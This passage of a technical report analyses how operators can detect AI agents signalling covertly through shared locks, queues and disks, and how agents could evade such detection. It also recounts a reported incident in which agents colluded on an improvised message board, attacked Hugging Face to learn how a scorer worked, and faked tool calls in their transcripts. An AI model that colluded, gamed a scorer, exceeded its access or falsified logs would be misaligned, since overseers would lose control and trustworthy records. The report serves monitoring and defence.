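For each possible record *x*, the fraction compares the record's probability for an innocent pair with its probability for a signalling pair. The formula averages the logarithm of this fraction over innocent records. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero, and no detector can do better than chance. With natural logarithms, D is measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

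For example, suppose a lock is busy in 50% of ten-second windows when two agents are innocent, and in 55% when they are signalling. For a single window,

D = 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.55) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.45) = 0.005 nats,

and the largest possible margin is √(0.005 / 2) = 0.05. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% can therefore have a true-positive rate of at most 10%.

The bound is loose at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it allows a true-positive rate of 5.1%. But a detector using a single window could do no better than flag one busy window in 500 at random, which gives a true-positive rate of 0.11%.

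A detector with a large margin can still produce too many false alarms when nearly all pairs aren't signalling. A detector that caught all signalling with a false-positive rate of 5% would have a margin of 0.95, but on the platform with 1,000 agents it would produce about 25,000 false alarms in every window.

### How evidence accumulates

Relative entropies add up over independent observations, so *n* windows provide *n* times as much as one. In the lock example, this gives:

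| Windows | Relative entropy | Margin allowed by the bound | Largest margin actually possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 nats | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 2 nats | 1 | 0.68 |

At 400 windows, the bound no longer rules anything out, because no margin can exceed 1. But with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the best detector would still catch only about 14% of signalling pairs. Catching 95% at the same false-positive rate would take about 2,200 windows, or just over six hours. Catching 95% with a false-positive rate of one in a million would take about 4,100 windows, less than twice as many, which is the main argument for longer windows.

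In the long run, the lowest possible miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−*n*D). This result is the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) cite in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In the lock example, this rate eventually falls tenfold with every 460 additional windows.

The operator can combine this evidence with the base rate by writing Bayes' theorem in logarithms:

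ln (odds after the evidence) = ln (odds before) + Σ ln [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)]

Before any evidence, the odds that a given pair is the signalling one are 1 to 499,499, which gives log-odds of −13.1. Each busy window adds ln (0.55 / 0.5) = 0.095 to the log-odds, and each free window subtracts 0.105. For a signalling pair, the log-odds rise by about 0.005 per window on average, so reaching even odds takes about 2,600 windows, or more than seven hours. If the operator has narrowed the search to 950 pairs, the log-odds start at −6.9, and reaching even odds takes just under four hours.

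These times assume that the windows are independent and that the operator knows both distributions. In practice, the operator can estimate P from innocent agents but has to guess Q.

### Ghanem's minimum detectable rate

In August 2026, Ghanem applied this bound to AI agents and used it as the basis for r*, the bit rate below which an outside detector does no better than chance. Ghanem argues that this rate is fixed.

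The bound itself is sound, and Ghanem does not claim that the mathematics is new. The argument for a fixed rate, r*, is that agents can look more innocent by sending less information per round. As the relative entropy approaches zero, the true-positive rate approaches the false-positive rate, so detection should be impossible at any rate below r*.

No experiment supports this yet. The paper's result tables contain clearly labeled placeholders, which Ghanem says must be replaced with results from real runs. The suggestion that detection becomes possible at roughly one bit per round if agents have no tools is also a projection.

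The conclusion doesn't follow from the bound either. Sending less may reduce the relative entropy per round without bringing it to zero. If signalling at some low rate leaves 0.0001 nats per round, the operator can still reach a given level of confidence, but needs 50 times as many rounds as at 0.005 nats. The argument does support a minimum detectable rate for a given observation time, and this rate falls as the operator observes for longer.

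A detector that starts afresh with every session loses the evidence it has gathered, so Ghanem proposes linking sessions by stable agent identifiers and using sequential tests that accumulate weak evidence. These proposals also suggest that r* isn't a hard limit that holds however long a detector observes, because accumulating evidence wouldn't help below such a limit.

The paper's conclusion about tools also seems mistaken. Ghanem writes that giving agents tools lowers r* and shrinks the region where detection works. But r* is the rate below which detection fails, so lowering it would enlarge that region. If tools make signalling harder to detect, they should raise r*.

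### The square-root law

Researchers studying covert radio communication have worked out more precisely how much information can pass undetected over time. Bash and colleagues consider a sender, a receiver and a watcher who tries to detect whether the sender is transmitting. Both the receiver and the watcher hear the signal mixed with random noise. The sender and receiver share a secret, but the watcher may know every other detail of their method.

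Over *n* uses of the channel, the total noise power the watcher measures varies by an amount proportional to √*n*. If the sender's signal adds much more than √*n* to this total, the watcher can detect it with a simple power meter, but a smaller signal may be lost in the variation. Bash and colleagues proved that the number of bits the sender can transmit reliably without detection grows only with √*n*. As *n* grows, a sender who tries to exceed this limit will either almost certainly be caught or send a message that the receiver can't decode reliably.

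Relative entropy depends on the square of a small change. In the lock example, raising the busy share from 50% to 50% + δ gives a relative entropy of about 2δ² per window. Over *n* windows the total is 2*n*δ², and the bound on the margin is δ√*n*. Keeping that bound at 0.05 requires δ to shrink as *n* grows, which limits the expected number of extra busy windows, *n*δ, to 0.05√*n*. That is 5 among 10,000 windows, or 50 among a million.

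Suppose two agents could pass 10 bits in an hour at some fixed risk of detection. By the square-root law, they could pass 20 bits in four hours and 100 bits in 100 hours at the same risk. Their average rate falls from 10 bits an hour to one, and keeps falling over longer periods. Where the law holds, evidence accumulates, so no fixed rate stays safe indefinitely, contrary to Ghanem's claim.

But the total amount of information sent still grows without limit. Bash and colleagues point out that a significant amount can pass even though the long-run rate is zero. The law also concerns long observation times, while coding tasks often provide only a few dozen ten-second windows. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that researchers had not thoroughly examined the effect of a limited number of channel uses.

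The watcher in this proof also knows when a transmission would take place. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in their review of the field, *Hiding Information in Noise*, that a watcher without this information has to monitor a longer period, which allows the sender to transmit more. On an agent platform, the operator has to test many periods, which produces more false alarms. A day contains 135 periods of 640 seconds, the time that Gligor's key takes to leak. If the operator tests each period at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, and the tests are independent, about 13% of innocent pairs will set off at least one alarm a day. To reduce that to one pair in a thousand, the operator needs a false-positive rate of about 7 in a million for each test.

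### When a sender can match ordinary load

The square-root law holds only if signalling leaves some trace in the statistics. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) states the condition for channels with finite sets of inputs and outputs, where each output depends only on the current input. The law holds if no mixture of the output distributions produced by the sender's signals matches the output distribution when the sender is silent. If such a mixture exists, the relative entropy can be zero while information is passing, and collecting more observations then does not help detection.

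The closest analogue to a job queue is in Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels*. In their model, ordinary packets arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). They analyse two types of sender:

- One sender can only add packets to the ordinary traffic. The number it can add without detection grows with the square root of the number of ordinary packets.
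- The other can't add packets but controls when existing ones leave. The amount of information it can send through a queue grows in direct proportion to time, so it can keep up a fixed rate.

An agent that can signal only by submitting extra jobs raises the total job count when it signals. If a queue normally receives 10,000 jobs a day and they follow a Poisson process, the daily count has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so an excess of 300 jobs, or 3%, would stand out. Over 100 days, the total has a standard deviation of 1,000, so an average excess of 30 jobs a day, or 0.3%, would stand out equally clearly.

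The second case would apply to an agent that controls the timing of jobs it has to submit anyway. Counting the jobs would not reveal a message. In Soltani and colleagues' model, packets sent during the message have the same timing distribution as ordinary traffic, so a timing test would not reveal it either. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), an overview of the field, also describes queue timing channels as an exception to the square-root law, provided that the sender and receiver share a long enough secret.

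It is uncertain how far these results apply to agents. The fixed rate depends on matching the ordinary distribution exactly, and a Poisson process is unusually easy to describe. *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016) extends the analysis to renewal processes, in which the gaps between packets are still independent but can follow other distributions. Agents' jobs come in bursts and depend on the task, the model and the results of earlier commands. This pattern would be about as hard for an agent to imitate as for an operator to describe. Any lasting mismatch would add a small amount of relative entropy with each observation.

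But the sender may not need a complete description of the ordinary data from the start. According to the 2015 review by Bash and colleagues, research on hiding messages in digital files found that a model learned from examples can be enough to sustain a fixed rate, because the model improves with more examples. This works when the hidden message replaces part of the ordinary data. A radio sender can normally only add to the noise. An agent could either add to the ordinary load or replace part of it, since it produces some of that load itself.

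Ghanem's claim can therefore be true in some cases, although the relative-entropy bound alone doesn't establish it. The following table sets out when evidence accumulates:

| Situation | How the undetected total can grow | Does longer observation help? |
|---|---|---|
| The sender can only add to a stable load that the operator has measured well | With the square root of time | Yes |
| The sender's signalling matches ordinary load exactly | In proportion to time | No |
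| The operator has no stable measurement of ordinary load | In proportion to time, in some models | Only until uncertainty about ordinary load dominates |

The last row is probably the most common on agent platforms, because it requires no skill from the sender.

### How variable load reduces the margin

Ordinary load can vary in three ways that make detection harder. The first is random variation around a stable average. Suppose agent A normally holds a lock for 30 minutes an hour, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and signalling adds 30 seconds. If the hourly totals follow a bell curve, the relative entropy is

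D = δ² / (2σ²) = 0.5² / (2 × 5²) = 0.005 nats per hour,

where δ is the added time and σ is the standard deviation. The margin from one hour is at most 0.05. If the standard deviation were 10 minutes, the relative entropy would be a quarter as large and the margin at most 0.025. The operator would need four times as many hours to collect the same evidence, but could still collect it.

Busy and quiet periods can last a long time. If a lock tends to stay busy or free for 20 windows in a row, then 400 windows contain only about 20 independent periods. Suppose signalling raises the share of busy periods from 50% to 55%. The 400 windows then provide about 0.1 nats instead of 2, and the margin is at most 0.22. But long periods can also make signalling easier to detect, because a few short holds are easier to notice in a long quiet period than in an irregular record.

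The third, uncertainty about the average itself, is the most serious because more data may not help. Suppose the lock is busy in 45% to 55% of windows, depending on the task. After 10,000 windows, the operator can measure the busy share to within about one percentage point, but a result of 55% could still mean signalling or a task that needs the lock more often than usual. In AgentCgroup, even repeated runs of one task differed in length by a factor of 1.8.

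The same problem exists in radio. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* lists results showing that a sender can sustain a fixed rate when the watcher doesn't know exactly how strong the noise is. The 2015 review by Bash and colleagues attributes this to the watcher's lack of a constant baseline for comparison. The result holds even if the noise can vary only within limits.

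Making the baseline more specific can recover some of the lost margin. In the example where signalling raises the busy share from 50% to 55%, suppose A's work requires the lock in half of the windows. The lock is busy in 98% of those windows, whether or not A is signalling. In the other windows it is normally busy 2% of the time, but 12% of the time when A is signalling. The overall shares are still 50% and 55%. If the operator also records whether the work required the lock, the relative entropy is

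½ × [0.02 ln (0.02 / 0.12) + 0.98 ln (0.98 / 0.88)] = 0.035 nats per window,

seven times as much as before. Starting from 499,500 pairs, the time to reach even odds falls from more than seven hours to about 36 minutes.

The figures are invented, but whatever the figures, adding a reliable field to the records can't reduce the relative entropy, and may increase it a lot. The gain here depends on judging correctly when A needs the lock. If the platform adds random delays, it avoids part of the baseline problem, because it determines when they occur.

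Ghanem also concludes that improving detection requires additional signals rather than a better way of combining the existing ones. The bound applies only to detectors with the same access. An operator who has prompts, file changes and complete tool-call logs can therefore detect signalling that an outside monitor would miss.

### Senders that adapt to the detector

A sender that knows about a detector may adapt to it. This changes Q, the distribution of signalling records, and leaves the distribution of innocent records unchanged, so the false-positive rate stays the same, but the true-positive rate may fall without the operator noticing.

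Most published detection rates for covert channels come from tests on codes that were not adapted to evade the detector. Evidence from intrusion detection suggests that such rates can be misleading. Axelsson discusses an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise by a similar amount, but Axelsson suspected this was because the benign background traffic had stayed the same.

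Ghanem proposes testing a detector over several rounds, letting the signalling agents adapt after each one, and reporting how the detection rate changes. This would be more informative than a single rate, but the result would still depend on how capable the agents were.

In this plan, the agents may know the detector's full design but not the innocent runs used to set its threshold. An operator could do the same by keeping those runs and the threshold where agents can't read them. Ghanem's stricter limit on false positives, one in a thousand, requires about a thousand innocent runs. That rate produced 843,000 false alarms a day on the platform with 1,000 agents, so an operator with that many agents would have to set a much lower rate or test far fewer pairs.

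## What to do with an alarm

If an operator responds to an alarm by keeping fuller records of two agents for an hour, a false alarm costs very little. If the operator shuts both agents down, a false alarm can cost hours of work. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on the response. Suppose a response is worth B when the pair is signalling and costs C when the pair is innocent, and P is the probability that a flagged pair is signalling. The response is worthwhile on average if

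P · B > (1 − P) · C,

which means that P has to be above C / (B + C). Bayes' theorem turns this into a limit on the false-positive rate, where π is again the share of pairs that are signalling:

FPR < TPR · π / (1 − π) · B / C

The table applies both formulas to the earlier platform, after the operator has narrowed the search to 950 pairs, one of which is signalling. The detector's true-positive rate is 95%, and the ratios of benefit to cost are invented. The last column gives the average time before the evidence raises the probability that a signalling pair is signalling to the required level, using the earlier example of a lock that is busy in 55% of ten-second windows during signalling instead of 50%.

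| Response | B / C | Required probability of signalling | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Time to reach that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep more detailed records | 1,000 | 0.1% | Any | None |
| Separate the pair's resources | 100 | 1% | 10% | 75 minutes |
| Limit how fast a resource can change | 30 | 3% | 3% | 1.9 hours |
| Pause the agents | 10 | 9% | 1% | 2.5 hours |
| Stop the agents | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 3.8 hours |

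Keeping detailed records doesn't require an alarm here, because a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 950 chance of being the signalling one, slightly above the 1 in 1,001 needed to justify the records. An operator who can only stop agents would have to wait nearly four hours, while one who can separate resources could act after 75 minutes.

### From fuller records to a shutdown

After an alarm, the platform can keep more detailed records without interrupting the agents. It can sample the pair's processor use every ten milliseconds instead of every second, and save their prompts and file changes. Recording that begins with the alarm misses the events that caused it, so the platform can hold the last hour of detailed records for every pair under test and delete them if no alarm follows. Records don't stop a leak, so they are not enough when the secret is a key that can leak in 11 minutes.

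Separating the pair's resources closes a channel while both agents keep working. Each agent can have its own quota, or its own machine for queued jobs. A lock is harder to split because it usually protects something that both agents need to change. The operator can give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the changes later, but someone may then have to resolve conflicts. Separation also doesn't show whether the alarm was correct, because innocent agents would stop delaying each other too and the suspicious pattern would disappear either way.

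Where separation is impractical, the platform can limit how often a resource changes. Suppose it grants a lock only at the start of each minute. An agent can then convey about one bit a minute by taking the lock or leaving it free, so a 64-bit key takes 64 minutes to leak instead of 11. But the innocent agent in the earlier retry loop, which took a lock 56 times in about 11 minutes, would need 56 minutes for the same work.

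Pausing both agents stops the signalling and keeps their work intact, so an innocent pair can continue later. The platform should first wait for them to release any locks, since a paused agent that holds a lock blocks every agent waiting for that lock. A pause doesn't erase stored values, so if A fills a shared disk just before the pause, B can still detect this after it resumes. The operator should therefore give each agent its own disk quota before resuming them.

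Stopping an agent is the most disruptive response. Zheng and colleagues point out in AgentCgroup that killing an agent destroys its context, the record of earlier steps that the language model works from. Restarting the task may not reproduce the lost work, because agents' runs vary. A shutdown is easier to justify when other evidence supports the alarm, or when leaking a few more bits would do serious harm. Even then, the operator should save the context first, because an investigator will need it.

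### Automatic separation in COTSknight

Yao, Fang and colleagues, in *COTSknight* (2019), measured what happens when a system separates suspects automatically. COTSknight guards the cache that programs on a processor share. It uses two features that Intel added to its server processors for tuning performance. One reports how much of the cache each program occupies, and the other restricts a program to part of the cache. The system works as follows:

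1. It reads each program's share of the cache 1,000 times a second.
2. For each pair of programs, it calculates how much each share has changed since the last reading and multiplies the two changes. The product is negative when one program gains space while the other loses it. COTSknight sets all other products to zero.
3. It calculates the autocorrelation of these products and averages it over several windows, so that brief patterns fade.
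4. It applies a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each regular cycle in a series. A strong cycle means that the two programs keep displacing each other's data at regular intervals.
5. If the strongest cycle scores above 50, it gives the two programs separate parts of the cache, roughly in proportion to their recent use.

Yao and colleagues tested four kinds of cache channel on a real server, each alongside two ordinary benchmark programs. The signalling pairs scored well above 100 most of the time, and COTSknight identified all of them within five analysis windows.

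The COTSknight tests also included 60 groups of four innocent programs, or 360 pairs. About 80% of the innocent scores were below 5, and only about 2% were above 50. But one high score is enough to separate a pair, and COTSknight separated 6% of the innocent pairs, or about 22. These false alarms affected 21 groups, all among the 40 that used the cache most, so more than half of those busier groups had a false alarm.

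Shutting programs down this often would be very disruptive, but separation slowed the affected programs by less than 5% in the worst case. Some ran up to 9.2% faster because they no longer competed for the cache. On average, the affected groups ran about 1% faster. Monitoring four programs took less than 4% of the processor's capacity.

COTSknight can keep a pair separate until one program finishes, or only for a fixed time, which was 30 seconds in the tests. Lasting separation produced larger gains and losses than temporary separation, and its worst case was more severe. It also lets false alarms add up. If a detector with a 10% false-positive rate tested every pair every 51.2 seconds, and the results were independent, it would separate 90% of innocent pairs within about 19 minutes, leaving little advantage over separating them all from the start.

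In *Leveraging Cache Management Hardware for Practical Defense against Cache Timing Channel*, the same group tested an extended version on virtual machines. Two machines signalled while two others ran video streaming and a data-storage service. The signalling began after about 188 seconds, and the system split the cache about 4.5 seconds later. The pair's score then stayed near zero for the rest of the hour, and no other pair scored above 3. The test included only five innocent pairs, so it is weak evidence about false alarms. The response can also come too late, because at 1,000 bits per second, a speed within the range the group tested, 4.5 seconds is enough to leak Millen's 512-bit key eight times.

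Splitting a quota or a job queue between agents should be about as easy to automate as splitting a cache. The split might also help innocent agents, such as those in Lin's early system that spent most of their time waiting for one another. This is an inference, since Yao and colleagues tested neither agents nor software locks.

### Asking agents to declare what they need

An operator might reduce false alarms by asking agents to declare, before each tool call, which shared resources the command will use, how much of each, and for how long. The platform could then compare the declaration with actual use and look for signalling in the difference. For example, if an agent declares that a test suite will hold a lock for 40 seconds and it holds the lock for 41, only one second is unexplained, rather than all 41 without a declaration.

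A false declaration defeats this check. Suppose the test suite needs the lock for 4 seconds, but A declares 40 and holds the lock for 40. The difference between the declared and actual times is zero, so the detector finds nothing. This is worse than having no declarations, because a test on the original records might have flagged the long hold.

The operator should therefore keep testing the full records and treat each declaration as a claim to check. The operator can replay the command in a fresh container, as described earlier, or compare the declaration with earlier commands of the same type, so that a request for three gigabytes for a routine test run would stand out. A declaration made before the command runs is more useful than an explanation afterwards, because the agent can't adjust it to fit the telemetry.

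Many wrong declarations will be innocent, since a language model may have no basis for predicting how long an unfamiliar test suite will take. The operator would need to measure how inaccurate innocent agents usually are before treating a gap between declared and actual use as suspicious. Agents also shouldn't be able to read one another's declarations, because an agent could easily pass a message through the number it declares.

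### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised in a shared software repository. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, the same day that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

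The evidence that the agents had communicated came mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The transcripts also recorded how agents reacted to what they read. In one case, an agent inspected another agent's inbox on the board, reasoned that it would use the same convention, and created its own inbox. With a resource channel, an investigator would have to use statistics to infer such a link between reading and acting.

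The agents' written reasoning was also the main evidence of why they communicated. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted help or a way to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's figures fit this account. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of all 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

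An investigation like this is too expensive for routine alarms. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misreported some findings.

Resource use played only an indirect part. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the repository and made it unavailable, which led to a security investigation. The investigation found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the repository. OpenAI replaced it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Identifying who had communicated with whom required the messages and transcripts.

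OpenAI describes two other alerts, both from security monitoring, for network scanning on June 27 and unusual identity-related requests on July 19. Responders to the June alert found that agents were using the repository as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. A more sensitive detector would not have solved this problem, because staff already had an alarm and a correct explanation of it in June.

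OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and estimates in hindsight that the expanded monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It is also adding sensors for unusual workloads. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Resource records would rarely show that quickly whether an alert is false. In the lock example, even with good records of when A needed the lock, the evidence took about 36 minutes to reach even odds. Separating the pair's resources would give investigators more time, but they would have only the records collected before the separation.

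A resource channel would also have left much less to investigate. Message board entries contain words, names and replies, whereas a lock log shows only when one agent blocked another, and an encrypted message in those times looks like noise. OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the board's location, but a resource channel provides no such search term. It would also carry far less data. At 0.1 bits per second and eight bits per character, the first message on the main board, a 47-character request for help, would take more than an hour to send. The best remaining evidence would probably be the agents' prompts and reasoning, provided the agents had written about the signalling.

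### Protecting the audit trail

An audit trail that agents can alter is of little use for detection or deterrence. During the OpenAI incident, agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched ways to falsify them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In these calls, the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

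OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two statements may refer to different logs or different attempts.

Resource telemetry could help expose such fakes. In one of METR's examples, the transcript showed a command that should have printed a word and then waited. The output was a different word, and the command returned at once. A platform that timed each command from outside the container would have an independent record that the wait never happened.

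Older log entries also need protection from tampering and loss. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents materially altered the board, but can't rule it out. Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because container resets had erased it. An operator can reduce both risks by immediately sending each log entry to a machine that agents can't reach and that accepts only additions.

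The platform can also include in each entry a cryptographic hash of the previous one, a short code that changes if that entry changes. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash, and a copy of the latest hash kept on another machine will expose the edit. This doesn't help if the entry was already false when the platform wrote it.

A metric that agents can read may also serve as a channel. The repository at OpenAI did not hide users' activity from one another, so agents could see others installing packages before they began to exchange messages. A usage dashboard could reveal just as much. If agents can check how full a shared 100-gigabyte disk is, to the nearest gigabyte, each reading has 101 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If the platform instead reports only whether more than ten gigabytes are left, and updates this once an hour,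 the dashboard carries at most one bit an hour. Agents can still use the disk quota itself as a channel, but the dashboard adds little to it.

The response to an alarm can also leak information. If B can tell that it has received a separate quota, B learns that the detector flagged the pair, and A may have caused the alarm deliberately. Lasting separation limits this leak to about one bit. Separation that ends after 30 seconds could happen repeatedly, each time leaking more, so an operator who uses it should lengthen it after each alarm.
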